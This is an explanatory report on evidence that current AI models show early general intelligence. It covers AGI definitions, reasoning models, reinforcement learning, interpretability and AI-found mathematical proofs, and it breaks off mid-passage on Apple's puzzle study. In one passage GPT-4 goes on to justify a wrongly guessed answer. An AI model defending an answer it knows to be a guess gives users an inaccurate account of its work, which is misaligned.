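# Evidence of early general intelligence in current AI models: multi-step reasoning, self-explanation and self-improvement

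## Which abilities are said to be the foundations of general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Researchers agree on little beyond that definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in almost any kind of operation. Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, coined the term independently in 2001, and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. For years, only a small group of dissenting researchers used it. George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was suggesting that AGI had arrived or soon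 would.

People who see early general intelligence in current systems often point to the systems' ability to reason through many steps, explain how they reached a decision, and improve through feedback. Whether these are the right abilities to look for depends on how the systems work and which definition of AGI one accepts.

### Language models, reasoning models and harnesses

The systems in dispute are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Formally, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token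 at position t. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model produces whole answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that received high rewards. Pretraining uses existing text, which provides a target for every token, while reinforcement learning typically scores only the outcome, so a model can arrive at a way of solving a problem that appears in none of its training text. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or a test that a program must pass, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

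A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely in this way, to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can use earlier partial results and failed attempts.

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions, for instance by running code or searching the web. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, since developers often keep its inner workings private and users never use the model on its own. They concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

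"Learning" can also mean either a temporary or a lasting change. A model can pick up a rule from examples in its current text, but it loses the rule once that text is gone. Lasting change requires new training or an external store of notes. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or within the current text, but they think a robust system should acquire and keep new skills over time.

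### Four definitions of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". To make this testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. The paper divides cognition into ten components, including on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. A score of 100% means AGI, and GPT-5 reached 57%. The weights are equal to favour breadth, so exceptional mathematical ability cannot make up for an inability to store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and say they are measuring human-level AI, which does not necessarily predict how much work a system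 could automate.

Two objections concern what such a score would show. Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier efforts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with real human performance. They propose giving a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same tasks and tools as the system, then reporting where the system falls in the distribution of their results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the psychometric approach highly for its precise reference group, but points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether a system need only perform well when prompted or must also find things to do unprompted, as a well-educated adult does.

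In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as learning efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not met before. If two systems reach the same skill on equally unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is more intelligent. Chollet built a test on this idea, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The test assumes only basic notions that people have at birth or acquire very early, so it does not require English, for example. ARC Prize, which now runs these tests, defines AGI in *ARC-AGI Series* as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

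OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The natural evidence for this would be performance in actual jobs. ARC Prize considers the definition a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited data can "buy" skill at one task after another without ever building a system that can handle a task nobody prepared it for. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also lists looser economic definitions, including one based on $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's 2026 principles put less weight on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

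The fourth proposal uses a scale instead of a single threshold. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", reviewed nine earlier definitions. It separated how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them compared with people, which most of the definitions had mixed. It defines a general system as one that can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The system's level is the standard it reaches on most of those tasks.

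| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Online crowdwork by people |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
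| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

"Early general intelligence" here means roughly what Morris and colleagues call "Emerging AGI" on their scale. ChatGPT had already reached that level in 2023, but it was far from what most people mean by AGI, which they place at the Competent level. The scale is imprecise because they name no set of tasks and decline to fix the share a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high but below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also objected to the scale because it has six grades of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. They propose five degrees of generality instead.

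A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another, so the same experiment can be strong evidence under one definition and nearly irrelevant under the other. A system trained on expert data for every office job might meet OpenAI's definition, but ARC Prize would not call it AGI if it needed thousands of times more practice than a person to learn a new card game. A system that learned quickly but knew no history and could not follow speech would fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues.

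### The "Sparks" paper of 2023

The current argument began in March 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that Bubeck's team explicitly claimed that large language models show a form of general intelligence.

Bubeck's team distrusted benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare models. In an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck said that GPT-4 might have seen the questions during training and that most of them were too easy for it. So his team invented unusual tasks and judged the answers themselves. A New York Times report, which appeared in the Deccan Herald as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, described several of them. In the best known, GPT-4 had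 to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. It proposed arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top, to provide a flat surface for the next layer. The team also asked GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes.

In another test, GPT-4 drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical papers. Bubeck doubted that anyone had put such a drawing online, so copying seemed unlikely. His colleagues then deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to restore it, which it did. This is better evidence than the original drawing, because a memorised picture would not be enough to work out which part was missing from the altered code and where it belonged.

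Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-4 could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems and then make a mistake adding two numbers. It could not plan ahead. When asked to change one digit in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 so that the result changed in a specified way, it picked a digit more or less at random, whereas a person would try the digits in turn. If the guess was wrong, the model went on to justify it. It also could not produce new knowledge, such as a proof of a theorem that no human knew how to prove. These were the limits of one model in early 2023, before reasoning models. A chain of thought addresses the digit problem fairly directly because it lets a model try an option and discard it before answering.

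Critics mostly objected to the method. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the Times that companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity, and noted that the researchers called their own approach subjective and informal. They had chosen the tasks and graded the answers, and one good answer to a stacking puzzle doesn't show how often the model solves such puzzles. Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois was milder in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), finding interesting phenomena followed by "some really over-the-top claims". Outsiders could not settle the matter by repeating the trials. The Deccan Herald reports that Microsoft had tested a version without the later training against harmful output, and that the company described the public version as less powerful.

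In March 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's design nor its training data, so nobody could check whether an impressive answer was new or partly memorized. He considered this the most important question. He also argued that the problems of invented facts, unreliability and poor planning remained unsolved. His objection about the data is hard to answer. His remark that a calculator might equally count as an early, incomplete AGI is weaker, because a calculator does only one kind of thing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but already general. He and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that such generality was enough for AGI. Morris and colleagues replied that it was not enough if the system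 could write code or do mathematics only unreliably. Marcus later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

### Why reasoning, explanation and learning

All three abilities appear in some form in the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book. They expected an AGI to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding", to solve complex problems in many contexts, and to learn to solve problems that were unknown when it was created. When asked what separated GPT-4 from a search engine, which can also answer hard questions, Bubeck similarly said that GPT-4 "can explain itself" and that one can have a discussion with it.

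There are also practical reasons for choosing these abilities. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality because nobody can train a system in advance for every task it will meet. They also want a system to recognise the limits of its abilities, so that it asks for help when it should. Recognising those limits is part of metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking. A model's explanations are a rough proxy for metacognition, because it may give a sensible account of an answer without any access to what produced it, just as a student can justify a guess.

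The three abilities are also hard to separate in current models because they all involve the chain of thought. A reasoning model uses this text to work through a problem, and readers are tempted to treat it as the model's explanation. Reinforcement learning on the outcomes of these chains is also a main way to improve the model. It is therefore easy to mistake evidence about one ability for evidence about another.

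Multi-step reasoning, self-explanation and self-improvement together cover only part of cognition. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any one of these would be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people manage, but acknowledge that this link still needs empirical work. If they are right, strength in the first three abilities would be necessary for AGI but far from sufficient.

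### Scores and abilities

A test score measures performance on particular items under particular conditions. Testers use it to infer an ability, and psychologists call a test valid to the extent that this inference is justified.

A model's success on a test can mislead if the test was in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Google put a secret code in the files of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, so that people could check whether a model had been trained on them. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that GPT-4 could reproduce the code, and he concluded that the whole collection had been in its training data. Reproducing the code shows only that some text containing it was in the training data, but that is enough to undermine GPT-4's BIG-bench score as evidence of reasoning, since nobody can say which answers were recalled. Contamination also affects Chollet's grid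 puzzles, which were designed to reward fresh thinking. Reasoning models have nearly saturated the first version, and *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a high score on it reflects the competence that the puzzles should measure. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition, attributes new forms of contamination to the way frontier models' reasoning depends on what their knowledge covers.

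A model's failures can also be misleading about its abilities. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, at the Expert level because its pictures were better than most people can draw. Ordinary users often got worse results because they did not know how to phrase a request, and skilled users sold well-made prompts in online marketplaces. A poor picture from a clumsy prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do. Spelling and letter-counting mistakes by language models are likewise weak evidence about their reasoning. The models receive tokens instead of letters, and Burnell and colleagues treat the resulting errors as flaws of perception.

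Better tests cannot settle the disagreement over whether a definition of general intelligence should depend on how a system works. Morris and colleagues want to define AGI by what a system can do, whatever the mechanism. Burnell and colleagues adopt the same policy, but their entry on reasoning sets a condition on the mechanism by adding that automatic pattern matching would not normally count. Chollet's definition also needs to look beyond performance, because the same score shows more intelligence in a system that started with less prior knowledge and experience.

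## How do models reason in many steps, and what shows that they are not reciting?

When a model answers correctly, it may have recalled the answer from training or worked it out. Reasoning models at least have the means to work answers out, because they write out intermediate steps as they go.

### Why written steps help

A language model sends each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how long a calculation can be when each step needs the result of the previous one. Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups and the model reads a list of 200 swaps. To name the final cup immediately, the model has to work through the whole list in a single run, and as far as complexity theorists can tell, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap,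 each written position becomes input for the next run, so the model has to do 200 easy tasks instead.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes this precise for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Without a chain of thought, the network's depth limits how many operations it can do in sequence. With T written steps, the limit rises to T. If T can grow polynomially with the length of the input, some fixed-depth transformer can solve any problem that a polynomial-size logical circuit can, including every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The claim that transformers without a chain cannot do as much rests on unproven conjectures in complexity theory, but the experiments were consistent with it. On tasks that researchers believe to be inherently serial, transformers without a chain needed great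 depth or failed.

According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), reasoning steps add little to what a transformer can compute if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Under standard conjectures, such a transformer still could not always determine whether one-way roads connect two points on a map. The steps add considerably more if their number grows in proportion to the input's length.

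Both papers describe what a network could compute with the right weights. Training still has to find those weights.

### Training on checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts from a model that can already write plausible solutions. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, say 16, and an automatic check gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable.

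In one common version, the adjustment is proportional to Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(yᵢ | x). Here x is the problem, yᵢ is the i-th attempt, rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, and ∇ log p(yᵢ | x) is the change in the weights that would most quickly make that attempt more probable. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25.

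If habits such as checking a result or starting again turn up more often in successful attempts, training makes them more common. It also rewards reasoning that reaches the right answer by a bad argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an early demonstration of this kind of training in January 2025, in its report on the model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek applied it to a pretrained model without first training it on worked solutions, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

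When all 16 attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs at least an occasional success, which has led to a dispute about what it adds.

### Does reinforcement learning create ability?

The dispute depends on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries on average therefore has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

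Yue and colleagues used the measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They reasoned that if the training created new ability, the trained model should solve problems that the original model cannot solve even with many attempts. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with more attempts the originals caught up and then solved more of the problems. This happened at 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. They concluded that the training mostly made existing solutions more reliable, while narrowing the range of problems a model could solve at all.

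Training can raise a model's average accuracy while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. In a made-up case with two problems, the original model solves each 1% of the time, so its average pass@1 is 1% and its average pass@100 is 63%. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises to 45%, but average pass@100 falls to 50%.

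Luck can inflate pass@k. A model that guesses at random among 100 possible answers has a 63% chance of getting the right one at least once in 100 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought by hand for some of the math problems. They also added programming tasks, in which a program has to pass a set of tests.

A group at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). The group trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and scientific questions as well as mathematics and code. The trained model beat the original at every k on a range of tasks, including some that the original failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original was already good, the group saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. The original model had also been trained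 on the chains of a larger reasoning model, so the experiment did not test reinforcement learning on its own.

These findings are compatible. Short training on familiar mathematics seems mainly to make existing abilities more reliable, while long training on unfamiliar tasks can add new ones. The boundary between existing and new abilities is unclear, however, because a language model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, including every correct proof, and could therefore produce any of them given unlimited attempts. If an ability appears once in a billion tries before training and half the time afterward, the training has, for practical purposes, created it. Both experiments used models far smaller than those of 2026, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the later results in research mathematics.

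### More computation at answer time

Developers can also raise accuracy without changing the weights. The simplest way is to let the model write a longer chain of thought, which gives it more serial steps and more chances to notice a mistake. Another is to take many attempts and choose the most common answer, which works when mistaken attempts reach different answers while correct ones agree. DeepSeek's model went from 71.0% to 86.7% on the same competition when the researchers took a majority vote over 64 attempts.

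If a model solves a problem only once in 100 tries, a reliable checker can find the correct answer, but a vote among the answers can't. With a checker, one success is enough, so pass@k becomes the success rate that matters. Formal mathematics has such a checker, which helps to explain why companies have used so much computation on it. OpenAI says it ran 10,000 copies of its system for 88 hours for one result on the equations of fluid flow (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, 2026).

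### Steps inside the network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked for reasoning inside the company's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku, mostly as it answered without a chain of thought. They trained a substitute for parts of the network that was easier to interpret. It was built from features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they then used a method called circuit tracing to map which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the next word. Because a trace made on a substitute is only a hypothesis about the original network, they tested it by suppressing or adding features in the original mid-run and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

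One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so an association between the names would be enough to produce the right answer. The trace did contain such a direct link, but it also contained a route with an intermediate step, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The swap convinced the blogger ht0324, in a review also called *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that the features cause the answer rather than just correlate with it. That seems right, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento.

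In another case the model had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they added features for "green", it wrote one ending in "green". The model was choosing a final word in advance and writing the line to lead to it. Bubeck had thought GPT-4 could not plan ahead, but this small, later model did so over the length of a line.

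The Anthropic researchers said that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these traces captured only part of what the network did. The published cases, which are the successes, show that intermediate steps and planning occur inside a language model, but it is unclear how often a correct answer depends on them.

### Hard problems with hidden answers

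Evidence from outside the network comes from problems whose solutions the model cannot have seen. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built the benchmark FrontierMath from unpublished problems with definite answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, in each of two runs reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and eight different problems across both runs. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for the model of the same name. The Chinese outlet QbitAI gave the figure as 97.6%, on a corrected set of 43 problems that Epoch AI had issued in June. The 2025 and September 2026 scores therefore come from different versions of the test, but errors in the old problems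 cannot account for a rise this large.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which raised a worry about contamination. Epoch AI keeps the other 20 hidden. If OpenAI's models had benefited from that access, they should do worse on the hidden problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems open to OpenAI and 55% of the hidden ones. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the open problems and 42% of the hidden ones. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. With 20 hidden Tier 4 problems, the check could miss a modest advantage, but it gives no sign that leaked solutions explain the score.

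FrontierMath requires an answer but no proof, so a model can sometimes succeed by spotting a pattern or using an unproved shortcut. First Proof, a project by research mathematicians, requires proofs. Its contributors submitted problems from their own research that they had solved but whose proofs they had never posted anywhere. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an early attempt at the first ten problems. For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty experts refereed 39 attempted proofs without knowing who had written them. Seven of that round's ten problems received at least one passing proof.

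### The Erdős problems

An open problem has no complete solution for a model to recall. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős on how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites this as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

A single success doesn't show how often models succeed. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and how much mathematicians helped. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) designed a test to address these complaints. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems Erdős posed, picked 68 open conjectures that he thought were interesting,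 difficult and each worth a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, with an offline library of papers but no human help or internet access.

GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but the solution cost $405 and does not count.

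That third conjecture was Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two {1, 2, 4, 8} have this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra's construction shows that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is big enough.

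Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, which do not count towards the score. Astra then solved five conjectures at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Astra's result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
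| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of the problems in every attempt and two more in one attempt out of three, while 172 attempts at 56 others produced no solutions. Spending more produces more solutions, but the amounts tried were not enough to solve most of these problems.

The score probably understates mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit-distance result as an example. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. The problems were also solved faster than Astra's 3% would suggest. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) recorded 17 of the 68 as solved, many in a mass release by OpenAI. Models trained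 after that date may have seen the solutions, so Epoch AI can compare them fairly only on the remaining problems.

### Checked proofs and company claims

Lean confirms that code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to confirm that this is the statement they care about. Outsiders have checked this much more thoroughly for some AI-written proofs from the autumn of 2026 than for others.

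The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked the most thoroughly. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The communities' first-hand account of these checks contradicts a later claim in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) that nobody outside the team had reported confirming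 the statement.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking that version on 26 November, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of Berkeley later published a six-page account for human readers. MeteoWeb's article is a weak source, because it repeats Alpöge's joke that a written version ran to 250,000 pages as fact. As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay its $1 million prize for the problem, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

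Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps he had not yet mastered. This is strong evidence that a model can carry an argument beyond what its human partner can follow, but weaker evidence of what Claude would have found alone.

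OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is less clear-cut. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the equations can sometimes "blow up". A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI conceded that its models may have produced two different proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) recounts. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since announced a stronger result.

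In October OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence half of a problem about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. On 10 November, five outside physicists convened by the company said they were satisfied that the Lean statement matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which had not been published, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, remains open. On the same day in October, OpenAI also claimed a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast algorithms can be, and a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. It released the model's output for both so that experts could begin to examine it, but neither claim has been independently confirmed.

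The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October include evidence of every grade. They cover 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. Unusually, OpenAI also disclosed roughly how many problems it had posed, about 4,000, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The independent mathematicians it consulted did not endorse the results. Within a day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

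Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. McBurnett (2026, *After the heroes*), a blogger who says he understood none of the mathematics, downloaded all of these proofs and found them internally consistent. His check does not show whether each formal statement captures the problem named in the paper. Human readers will have to check the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which will take months or years.

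### New proofs from old ideas

Most of the ideas in a correct proof may still come from the training data. For example, Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines in eleven days, but Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this was a very demanding translation. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to do the same job, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

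Some of the results presented as new also draw on earlier work. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI said in its announcement that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

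Human mathematicians also combine known techniques, and doing so to find a new proof is reasoning by any ordinary standard. A model trained before the solutions to these open problems appeared could not have recalled them. The repeated attempts on the Erdős set also suggest that Astra was not reciting, since a model reciting one remembered text would be unlikely to vary its arguments. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, as did its four proofs of problem 126.

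It is harder to judge whether any of these proofs contains a major new idea. Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that Alpöge's code was so long and rough that it was impossible to tell at first whether it had either. All of these tests also gave the model the question to work on. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that in his own research "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them".

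## Does the reasoning hold when tasks grow longer or change form?

Solving a few very hard problems is weak evidence that a model can reliably solve easier ones. A system is brittle if it fails when a task changes but still requires the same skill. In language models, small errors can accumulate over a long task, rewording a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and a method that works on familiar problems can fail on longer or rarer ones.

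### Errors over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the result. Its chance of completing n steps is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and about 0.004% for 1,000.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) solves this formula for task length. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task a model completes with probability s has H = ln s / ln p steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. On a test of single steps, this gain of less than one percentage point would look trivial, but it lets the model handle tasks ten times as long.

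Error correction changes the result just as much. If a program runs each step three times and takes the majority answer, a step that was 99% reliable becomes 99.97% reliable, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%. Like a vote on whole answers, a vote on each step helps only if the attempts make different mistakes. A model that starts at the same 99% reliability but notices and repairs nine in ten of its own errors would have about a 90% chance of completing the 100 steps. In the mathematics of the previous section, Lean caught errors by rejecting faulty steps.

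*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied voting to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. Its harness split the work into single moves and held a vote on each. This method depends on being able to divide the task into small steps whose answers are easy to compare.

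The steps in real tasks also depend on one another. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier mistakes made later steps less accurate when models answered without a chain of thought. With chain of thought switched on, the model Qwen3 was still relatively accurate at the hundredth turn.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), from Apple, is the best-known study of reasoning on longer problems. It used puzzles instead of mathematics tests because the researchers could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a simulator could check every move. The four puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, one about swapping two rows of checkers, one about restacking blocks, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone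 else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

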